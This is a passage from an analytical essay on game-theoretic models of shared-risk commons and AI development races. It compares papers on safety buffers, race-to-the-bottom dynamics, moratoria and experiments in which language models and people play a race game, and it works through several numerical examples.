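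The argument requires that the others' claims exhaust the reservoir by themselves. If they would leave something, holding back may still pay. Suppose two users start from zero, and one expects the other to take a certain amount in the first year and then keep to whatever total proves safe. Diekert's payoff formula gives these best responses:

| The other user takes | Best response | Total | Chance of survival |
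|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 39% |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 0.97 or more | All that is left | 1 | None |

Over most of the range, the user gives way in part, as in the one-shot game. It gives up on the reservoir only when the other user is about to take nearly all of it. In the 2017 paper, Diekert describes each aggressive user as planning to take only an equal share, which is half when there are two users. According to the table, half is not enough to make grabbing the best response. The equilibrium is better supported in the 2015 version, where every user claims everything.

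### How much suspicion caution can withstand

Because the cautious and aggressive equilibria both exist, a user has to guess which one the others will follow. Diekert calculates how likely the others can be to act aggressively before a user is better off doing the same. That probability depends on how much the user gains from caution if the others are cautious and how much the user loses from it if they are not.

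Suppose ten users know that a total of 0.7 is safe. If they all keep to that total, each takes 0.07 every year, for a payoff of 1.32. If one user grabs everything beyond the others' shares, it gets 0.37 once, for a payoff of 0.61. If all ten grab, each gets 0.1 once, for a payoff of 0.32, and a user that holds back while the rest grab gets 0.07 once, for a payoff of 0.26. Caution therefore gains 0.71 if the others are cautious and loses only 0.05 if they grab, so it is the better choice as long as the chance that they grab is below about 93%.

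Diekert plots this break-even chance for ten users across all safe levels. Even with a 50% chance that the others are aggressive, caution is the better choice over a wide range of these levels, because grabbing a tenth of a doomed reservoir is worth little more than the share a cautious user would have had anyway.

However, the calculation assumes that the nine other users are either all cautious or all aggressive. If each decides independently, a single aggressive user is enough to destroy the reservoir, and anyone who grabs at the same time splits the remainder with few competitors. Grabbing then becomes the better choice once each of the nine has about a 17% chance of doing so. Ten users can therefore be fairly confident in each other individually and still have good reason to empty the reservoir.

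Diekert suggests that users might improve on the cautious equilibrium by agreeing on the group's best step and threatening to empty the reservoir the following year if anyone goes further. In his example, this would work for up to seven users starting from zero. With eight, a cheat could gain more by taking 64% of the reservoir in the first year than by keeping the agreement, so the threat would not deter it. Even in a smaller group, carrying out the threat would destroy the users' own water, so they might prefer to forgive the cheat.

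### Unequal users and other ways of sharing

Diekert assumes that all users are alike. If they differ in patience, the least patient one determines whether the group can stay at a safe level. Five users with a discount rate of 5% would all stay at any safe level above 0.38. If one of them has a rate of 25%, the safe level must be at least 0.53, because below that this user gains by going further even if the other four do not. Diekert expects that a contract giving impatient users a larger share could offset these differences. But he assumes that users cannot make binding agreements, so they would need some other reason to keep to the contract.

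Equal sharing after the first year reduces the total that users take, but it does not change the number of users at which the buffer disappears. A user who pushes the total up keeps the extra water for one year and then shares the higher level with everyone. If it could keep its larger amount every year, two users would take a total of 0.63 instead of 0.50, and five would take 0.89 instead of 0.75. The buffer would still disappear at exactly eight users, because a user deciding whether to take the last of the water expects no later years in which to share anything.

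The timing of the loss matters much more. Users in this model keep the first year's water even if they cross the threshold. Diekert also considers the reverse order, in which users learn whether the reservoir has collapsed before they can use any water, and he proves that a lone user still takes a single step. For several users starting from zero, the total step then becomes (1 + Nr)/(3 + 2r + Nr). Eight users stop at 0.55 instead of taking everything, and no finite number of users reduces the buffer to zero in the cautious equilibrium. The complete loss of the buffer therefore depends on users being able to keep the water they take even if the reservoir collapses.

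### Limits on speed

The single step at the start also requires that users can move as far as they like in one year. Otherwise they advance in stages, and Diekert shows that they then stop earlier because each stage they survive gives them more to lose.

The effect can be large. Suppose each of five users can raise its use by at most 0.02 a year, or 0.1 for the group. They reach 0.5 after five years, then rise to 0.54 and stop. Without the limit, they would have jumped to 0.75. Under the same group limit, eight users would stop at 0.6 instead of emptying the reservoir. A speed limit can restore part of the buffer even though it doesn't set a stopping point. But Diekert warns that if the amount within reach grows over time, so does the temptation to grab it, and users who doubt each other have a strong reason to act first.

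### When the size of the overshoot matters

In the basic model, crossing the threshold by a little is as bad as crossing it by a lot. Diekert relaxes this assumption by letting users live off the water left in the reservoir when it collapsed. A large overshoot then does more harm than a small one, and a lone owner may approach its final level in several steps. With a discount factor of 0.75, most of the advance still comes in the first step, but with 0.95 the owner spreads it out more.

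Two competing users still make their whole advance in one step at both of these discount factors, and they take several steps only when the factor is about 0.998 or higher. Competition therefore makes the advance too fast as well as too large, because each user ignores the extra damage that a bigger overshoot would do to the other.

If the resource does not renew itself, the threat of collapse protects less of it. Diekert's example is a mine whose shafts may cave in if the owners extract too much in one year. Fear of a cave-in can slow extraction in the early years, but once the remaining ore is low enough, the owners race each other as they would without the threat. They may still be better off on average than if the mine could not collapse.

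### Disasters that take time to appear

Salt water may take years to reach the wells after the users cross the threshold. Diekert argues that the rule of a single early step still holds with such a delay. The users can't change what they did last year, so the danger it created acts like a lower discount factor, and they gain nothing by splitting the step. But the delay makes crossing the threshold less harmful to them, so the size of the step will usually change.

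In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) reach a different conclusion for a single planner who can still limit the damage after crossing. They use "the legacy of the past" to mean the chance that a catastrophe is already on its way. Suppose a step had a 30% chance of crossing the threshold, and collapse follows a crossing after ten years on average. The legacy falls to about 14% after ten years without a collapse, and to about 5% after twenty. A delay therefore makes transition risk resemble state risk, because a player that has stopped advancing remains in danger for some time.

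The planner's response depends on whether cutting back would reduce the damage. If it would, a high legacy makes the planner retreat at first and then advance again as the danger fades, possibly beyond the starting point. Liski and Salanié give the example of a government that imposes a strict lockdown early in a pandemic and later relaxes it. In this case the planner can stop testing the threshold and later resume, which never happens in Diekert's model. If cutting back would do little good, a high legacy makes the planner advance further, to enjoy the benefits while they last. This fatalism resembles the aggressive equilibrium, except that restraint seems pointless because of past actions rather than other users. Rivals might be even more fatalistic, since each could expect the others to give up too, but this cannot be tested in a model with one planner.

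### Who bears the loss

Users in Diekert's model push too far because one user's mistake harms everyone. In Chen (2020), *A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold*, the players also face a common unknown threshold, but only the one who crosses it suffers the loss and leaves the game. The others can learn from that player's attempt without risking a loss themselves, so each has a reason to let someone else go first. A shared threshold therefore produces a rush toward it only if the damage is also shared.

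Similar forces operate between generations. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Pitsuwan considers successive generations deciding whether to use a risky technology. Each generation keeps the material benefits of its own experiment, which encourages it to take too much risk. But a successful experiment also encourages later generations to experiment further, so an earlier generation may experiment less than it should. He finds that equilibria can have too much experimentation or too little.

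Diekert acknowledges that few real resources follow his pattern of one test followed by either collapse or lasting restraint. The North Atlantic herring fishery, which he discusses in the 2015 version, fits it poorly. The stock collapsed in the late 1960s and took almost 30 years to recover, despite a complete ban on fishing. By the end of the 1990s, the spawning stock was above 6 million tons. When the fish changed their range in the early 2000s, the fishing nations disagreed over how to share them and overfished again. According to the model, the recent collapse and the value of the stock should have made them cautious, but the model assumes that users already agree on their shares.

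## When only the front-runner can cross the threshold

The danger in a front-runner race depends only on whoever is ahead, unlike in a commons. Armstrong and colleagues built a simple model of this case, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so that level is the buffer in this model.

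A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, suggests that firms might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may not be a great advantage, or because a disaster may threaten a wider economy they care about.

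### How a lead protects safety

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. It would then win with a chance of success just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile if

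s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore keep a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. At any higher level, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the runner-up expects a payoff of 0.2 from staying behind and slightly less from overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could expect 0.3 from staying behind but almost 0.4 from overtaking. Halving the lead to 0.1 also halves the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%. A lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe.

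This competition leaves both teams worse off. With a lead of 0.2, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2. If both took full precautions, the same team would win, but the leader would get 1 and the runner-up 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with only a brief justification, but Δ/e is the safest of several equilibria. If the runner-up has cut its safety to s − Δ, the leader has to stay at s to remain in front, and neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone. This holds for any s from Δ up to Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety could settle anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on how much safety each team expects the other to give up. The range shrinks to a single level, Δ, only when enmity is 1.

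A faster rival therefore makes the leader in the race take more risk, whereas a player in the one-shot commons holds back by half a unit for each unit it expects its rival to advance. If the runner-up's capability rises by one unit, the leader cuts its safety by 1/e units, where e is enmity, so the cut is two units when enmity is 0.5. The cut is larger when enmity is low because the leader's safety is then a larger multiple of its lead.

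### More teams and more information

A team in third place adds no danger of its own, since it has even less reason to undercut the leader than the runner-up does. More teams increase the danger only because they tend to narrow the gap at the top. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to µ, where a high µ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. With n teams, the average lead is then µ/(n + 1). If µ is no larger than e, the overall chance of disaster is

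1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

The model also covers teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds d to its chance of disaster. These effects balance when s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). In both cases, the safety level is capped at complete safety. The table gives the overall chance of disaster when µ is 1.

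| Enmity | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | None | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows the exact gap also knows how large a cut in precautions would put it in front, while an ignorant team can't tell whether a cut would change the outcome. But when enmity is low and ability matters little, full information can be safer than partial information, because a team that knows only that its own capability is low will skimp on precautions even if it is far ahead.

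Adding teams raises the risk in all these cases, but it can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and it is unlikely that all five have low capability.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging or building trust, but point out that secrecy about capabilities may undermine the trust agreements need. Their result concerns what teams know before making a single choice, so it does not settle what happens when rivals can watch each other's progress and respond.

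### Racing for a prize of negative value

The lowest payoff in this model is 0, so a team never regrets being in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race that can leave its participants worse off. The firms in the paper's model want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays AGI.

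If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of the total into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which AGI's expected value for firms turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

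A much simpler contest shows how both results can arise. Each firm spends a share a of its resources on speed, and its chance of winning equals its part of all the firms' speed. If it wins, disaster follows with probability a. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 1. In equilibrium, each of n firms spends a share of

(n − 1)/(3n − 1)

on speed. With two firms this is 20%, and each firm's expected gain is 0.20. With three it is 25%, and they break even. With five it is 29%, and each firm expects to lose 0.14. But a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.27, because the other four would still run a 27% risk of disaster and it would have no chance of winning. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, and none of them gains by leaving.

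The example leaves out the size of each firm's budget, which matters in the full model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but that their effect on the chance of doom changes sign at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then work on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI but could make it more dangerous in a concentrated market.

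Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms hurry, but it can also make them delay entry to learn from a rival's experiment. A race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

Firms move faster both because they want to win and because they don't account for harm to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research effort would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference to the contest for the prize and the rest to the danger that each lab imposes on the others.

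Those percentages are only illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose the assumed speed. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab, so a lab that is behind still adds to the danger. The model therefore combines a front-runner race with a shared-threshold commons. As in the other models, more labs mean more total risk, at least in the cases Gan calculated.

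### When costlier ruin does not slow the race

One might expect rivals to slow down if the disaster they risk is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. Two players decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the cost of ruin to each player. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

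- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V is above I/π. But leading has a positive expected value only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

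Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI is safe, deploying it costs 10, and each player loses 100 if it causes ruin. The suicide region then covers AGI values from 12.5 to 37.5. If AGI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player would prefer to lead. If the loss from ruin doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 62.5. The larger loss makes the race worse for both players but gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

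Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The damage from war then counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

A larger loss from ruin can even speed up deployment if players believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If ruin means a loss of 100, going first reduces the player's expected loss by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would then deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the loss from ruin, and both players can have it at once, although they can't both be right about who is safer.

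Tan proposes closing the suicide region by making the leader alone liable for unsafe deployment or by giving the follower a share of the prize. In the example where ruin costs 100, a share of 40% would delay deployment until AGI was worth 62.5, at which point the two players together would expect to break even. The liability would have to be twice the cost of ruin to have the same effect. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much collateral against a global catastrophe, though a smaller amount would still discourage early deployment.

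### When self-interest leads to a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in virtually every economically relevant field. Each state can pause, which removes all risk from its own program, or race, which improves its chance of winning but creates a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

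Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and C is 2. If technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model), the formulas give these expected payoffs for one state:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Both do much better when both pause, so they face a problem of trust. If C is below about 1.6, each state prefers to race whatever its rival does. If C is above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even if its rival races.

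When one state is more capable than the other, it may be the only one to pause. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.2, with the other values unchanged. The front-runner does best to pause whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard does best to race, which raises its chance of overtaking the paused front-runner from 12% to 38%. It would join the pause only if C were above about 3.6. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the front-runner safer, but here the laggard still has some chance of winning, so its recklessness matters.

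A moratorium is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or technological uncertainty is greater. Greater uncertainty helps because extra speed is worth less when it has less effect on who wins. If that uncertainty doubles to 0.2, evenly matched states are willing to join a mutual pause once C exceeds about 0.8, and they pause unilaterally once C exceeds about 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence that a moratorium is feasible. A government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk without being willing to stop while a rival continues, and polls do not show how leaders would weigh a disaster against losing the race. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates, and they expect that adding more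 states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### Why the conclusions differ

Tan differs from Roussel and colleagues on what a player can expect if it holds back. In Tan's comparison, the alternative to leading is following, so somebody always deploys. If both players could instead wait and get 0, each player's choice would depend on what it expected its rival to do. In the earlier example, where AGI is worth 30 and ruin is a loss of 100, deploying would mean an expected loss of 6, so a player would wait if it expected its rival to wait and go first only if it expected its rival to deploy. The same is true throughout the suicide region, so the region has the same structure as the problem of trust in the moratorium model. When ruin is worse, players might race to their own expected loss in more situations, but in all of them they could also agree to wait.

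Tan assumes the rival will go ahead because the race is already under way. He uses the same point to explain the contrast with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In that model, the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. But players can still stop a race that has begun, and whether they do depends largely on whether each believes the other would stop.

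In the moratorium model, states pause if ruin would be bad enough, even when they expect their rival to race. This result depends not only on trust but also on the assumption that the winner's own precautions determine the risk. A state that pauses may still win, and then there is no disaster. In Tan's basic model, AGI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it, so a player that expects its rival to deploy cannot reduce the danger by holding back. If the risk in the moratorium model were 15% whoever won and whatever they had chosen, C would cancel there too, and racing would always be better.

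The same point applies to Armstrong and colleagues' race. Suppose a disaster costs every team an additional amount L. The runner-up can overtake only by accepting a chance of disaster that is higher by at least Δ, so the extra loss makes undercutting less attractive. The leader can now keep a safety level of

Δ(1 + L)/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and an L of 1, its safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Costlier ruin therefore protects the buffer when a player has to add to the danger in order to win. It gives no protection when a rival is certain to create the same danger anyway.

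The better assumption for AI depends on why a system might be unsafe. If the main danger comes from skipped tests and weak safeguards, the winner's choices affect the risk, and the prospect of a severe disaster should deter developers from taking risks. If nobody yet knows how to make the technology safe, a careful developer may be little safer than a careless one, and Tan's assumption fits better. The moratorium model is optimistic because a pause removes the danger completely and one of the two states still wins a safe superintelligence. Its players also choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume.

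### People and language models in a race game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had large language models play a repeated race game that Domingos and Han had earlier run with people. In each round, two players simultaneously choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns them more that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

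The winner then risks a setback that wipes out all its points. If the winner chose Unsafe every time, the chance of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The chance is proportionally lower if it chose Unsafe less often. A loser keeps the points it earned during the rounds, however recklessly either player behaved. A player's Unsafe choices can therefore cause a setback only for that player, so the game cannot test how people respond to a disaster they would share.

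The incentives still change sharply with the level of risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each at the lowest risk but 7 at the highest. A simplified evolutionary model, in which more successful strategies spread through a population, predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest.

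People did not switch so sharply. They chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds, and Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two higher levels of risk. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so or if they were behind. Both patterns resemble the undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which pressure from a rival makes a player give up safety. But they come from exploratory analyses. A player who copies a rival may also be retaliating or following an example instead of working out how to win. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test before the race, was almost unrelated to how often they chose Unsafe.

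The language models differed much more from one another. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the predicted switch, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

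These rates may be weak evidence of how AI systems would act in a real race. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions that required it to update the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. That model was not among the seven whose rates they compared with human play, and those seven may understand the game better. But wording had a large effect on several of them. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised their rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

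Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither chose it steadily more often as the number of players grew. The payoffs for each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence against the theoretical prediction that more competitors mean more danger.

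## When one player's caution raises everyone's risk

Slowing down usually makes a developer's own system safer, but it can let a less careful rival win, and everyone then faces the rival's risk instead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh list fear of this outcome among the obstacles to pacing. When prominent researchers called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. Some AI companies' rules for when to stop development rely on the same reasoning.

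The argument has four premises: caution slows a developer down, the delay lets a rival take the lead, the rival is less careful, and the winner's level of care determines whether disaster strikes. Tan uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up while it tests its systems for safety. He points to safety researchers who resigned from leading AI companies in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Their resignations suggest that safety work and speed conflict, but they don't show how much a given precaution slows a developer down, and the argument depends heavily on that amount.

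### Adding up the risk

Let p be the careful player's chance of winning, r₁ the risk of disaster if it wins, and r₂ the risk if its rival wins. The total risk is

p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂.

Suppose the careful player has a 60% chance of winning and a 20% risk of causing a disaster if it wins. A buffer would halve that risk to 10%, but also halve its chance of winning to 30%. Whether the buffer lowers the overall risk depends on how likely the rival is to cause a disaster if it wins instead.

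| Risk if the rival wins | Total risk without the buffer | Total risk with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 20.5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% |
| 40% | 28% | 31% |

The buffer lowers the risk in some cases and raises it in others. In the 30% of cases where the careful player still wins, the risk falls by 10 percentage points, which takes 3 points off the total. In another 30% of cases, the rival wins instead because of the buffer, and the risk rises from 20% to the rival's level. This adds 6 points to the total if the rival's risk is 40%, but only 1.5 points if it is 25%.

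If p′ and r₁′ are the careful player's chance of winning and its risk once it keeps the buffer, the buffer raises the total risk when

r₂ > (p·r₁ − p′·r₁′)/(p − p′).

A buffer can therefore make everyone safer even when the rival is less careful, as it does in the example against a rival with a 25% risk. The effect depends just as much on how far the buffer slows the careful player. If the same buffer still left that player with a 50% chance of winning, it would raise the total risk only against a rival whose own risk was above 70%. Dropping out, by contrast, raises the total risk whenever the rival is more dangerous than the player that left. The argument is therefore much stronger against leaving the race than against precautions that slow a player only slightly.

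### A commons with a rival that misjudges the danger

In the one-shot commons, a rival that judges the danger correctly takes up half the room that a player's restraint leaves, so the total danger still falls. A rival that underestimates its own contribution takes up more. The calculation below, which does not come from a published model, shows how much the rival must underestimate its contribution before restraint raises the total danger.

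Let the careful player advance by x and its rival by y. Each unit of the rival's advance adds w to the chance of disaster, but the rival believes that it adds only w′. The rival therefore tries to maximize y(1 − x − w′y), and stops at

y = (1 − x)/(2w′).

If the careful player holds back by one unit, the rival advances by another 1/(2w′), which adds w/(2w′) to the true danger. This addition is one half when the rival is right about the danger. It exceeds the unit the careful player gave up only if w is greater than 2w′, that is, if the rival's advance is more than twice as dangerous as the rival thinks.

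However, a rival that mistaken would push the total past the level at which disaster is certain, whatever the careful player did, so restraint would be useless rather than harmful. Restraint can do harm only if something else makes the rival stop earlier, such as an additional loss, L, that it would suffer in a disaster. This loss lowers the rival's stopping point by L/2 but leaves the condition w > 2w′ unchanged. The table gives the true chance of disaster when w is 1 and L is 1/2.

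| What the rival believes each unit adds (w′) | Careful player advances 0.4 | Careful player advances 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 45% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 95% |

In the last row, the careful player's restraint leads the rival to advance from 0.5 to 0.75. The rival thinks the chance of disaster has fallen from 60% to 50%, but it has actually risen. This increase is small compared with the reduction that better information could bring. If the careful player stayed at 0.4 and convinced the rival of the true danger, the chance of disaster would fall from 90% to 45%.

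### Whether the player behind goes ahead

The total-risk formula treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but a rival that is behind can choose to wait. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when it does. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. Each state's knowledge can rise over time from level 1 to level 3. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but also makes a disaster more likely. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing to the rival lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between them, which is less than 1.

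Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning. If enmity is high and its technology is fairly effective, it takes the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting corners. A runner who is even with the leader has less reason to cheat, and one who is far behind gives up.

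This example uses the values behind one of the paper's charts, where a state has a 1% chance of reaching the next level in each period. The leader's weaker version has a 13% chance of winning at each attempt and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard's best version is equally powerful, but the laggard understands it less well, so it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, the model's rules imply that the laggard tries anyway, because it will almost certainly lose if it waits. The overall risk of disaster is then about 41%. If the laggard catches up to level 2, both states use the weaker version and the risk falls to about 7%. With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7% whether it catches up or not.

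In the high-enmity case, the leader's caution can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the laggard believes it will last. If the leader waits for level 3 while the laggard keeps trying, the risk rises from 41% to about 70%. If the laggard is sure that the leader will wait, it does better to wait too, and the risk falls to about 3%. But the laggard has good reason to doubt that the leader will wait, because the leader would gain by using its weaker version as soon as the laggard held back.

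Stafford and colleagues also find that a leader may move early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappears if a disaster would hurt only the state that caused it, though competition still leads states to take risks. The motive resembles Tan's saviour premium, except that here the laggard really is more dangerous, because it knows less.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can hold back as long as the most powerful version it can build carries a disaster risk above about 17% per attempt. If research lowers that risk to slightly below 17%, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Large safety improvements still help. Small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states may already be using their most powerful versions. A careful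 developer that shares a partial safety technique with a rival may therefore encourage the rival to use a more powerful version than it otherwise would.

### What a lead can pay for

A player with a large enough lead can slow down and still stay ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, so a larger lead allows a larger buffer. The moratorium model can show how large a lead is enough.

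In that model, where only racing is risky, a front-runner's pause lowers the total risk even if the laggard races on. With a lead of 0.2 and a technological uncertainty of 0.1, the pause cuts the total risk from 15% to about 6%. But this result depends on the two states being equally dangerous when they race. The table uses the model's formula for who wins and keeps the front-runner's racing risk at 15%, but allows a higher risk for the laggard, which is assumed to race whether or not the front-runner pauses.

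| Front-runner's lead | Chance of winning if it races | Chance of winning if it pauses | The pause raises total risk if the laggard's risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 62% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% | No level |

If the states are evenly matched, a one-sided pause can raise the total risk even if the laggard is less than twice as dangerous as the front-runner. If the front-runner leads by 0.3, the pause lowers the total risk even if the laggard is certain to cause a disaster when it wins. A slowdown that removed only part of the front-runner's risk would do less good for the same loss of speed.

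A leader can also offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the race, a bargain studied in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). The paper's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Money would work less well, because the laggard would know from the start that the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word.

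But when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard too far behind cannot make a credible threat, and one close behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

### When the loser builds it too

The total-risk formula also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption, though they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If both players are certain to build their systems, and each system can independently cause a disaster, it no longer matters who is first. The total risk becomes 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which always falls when one player becomes safer. In the example with the 40% rival, the buffer would reduce the total from 52% to 46%.

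Intermediate cases are more realistic. Suppose the loser might also build its system and the winner cannot make it safer. If the chance of this exceeds one in three, the buffer lowers the total risk even against the 40% rival. The argument against caution therefore depends on the race ending fairly decisively.

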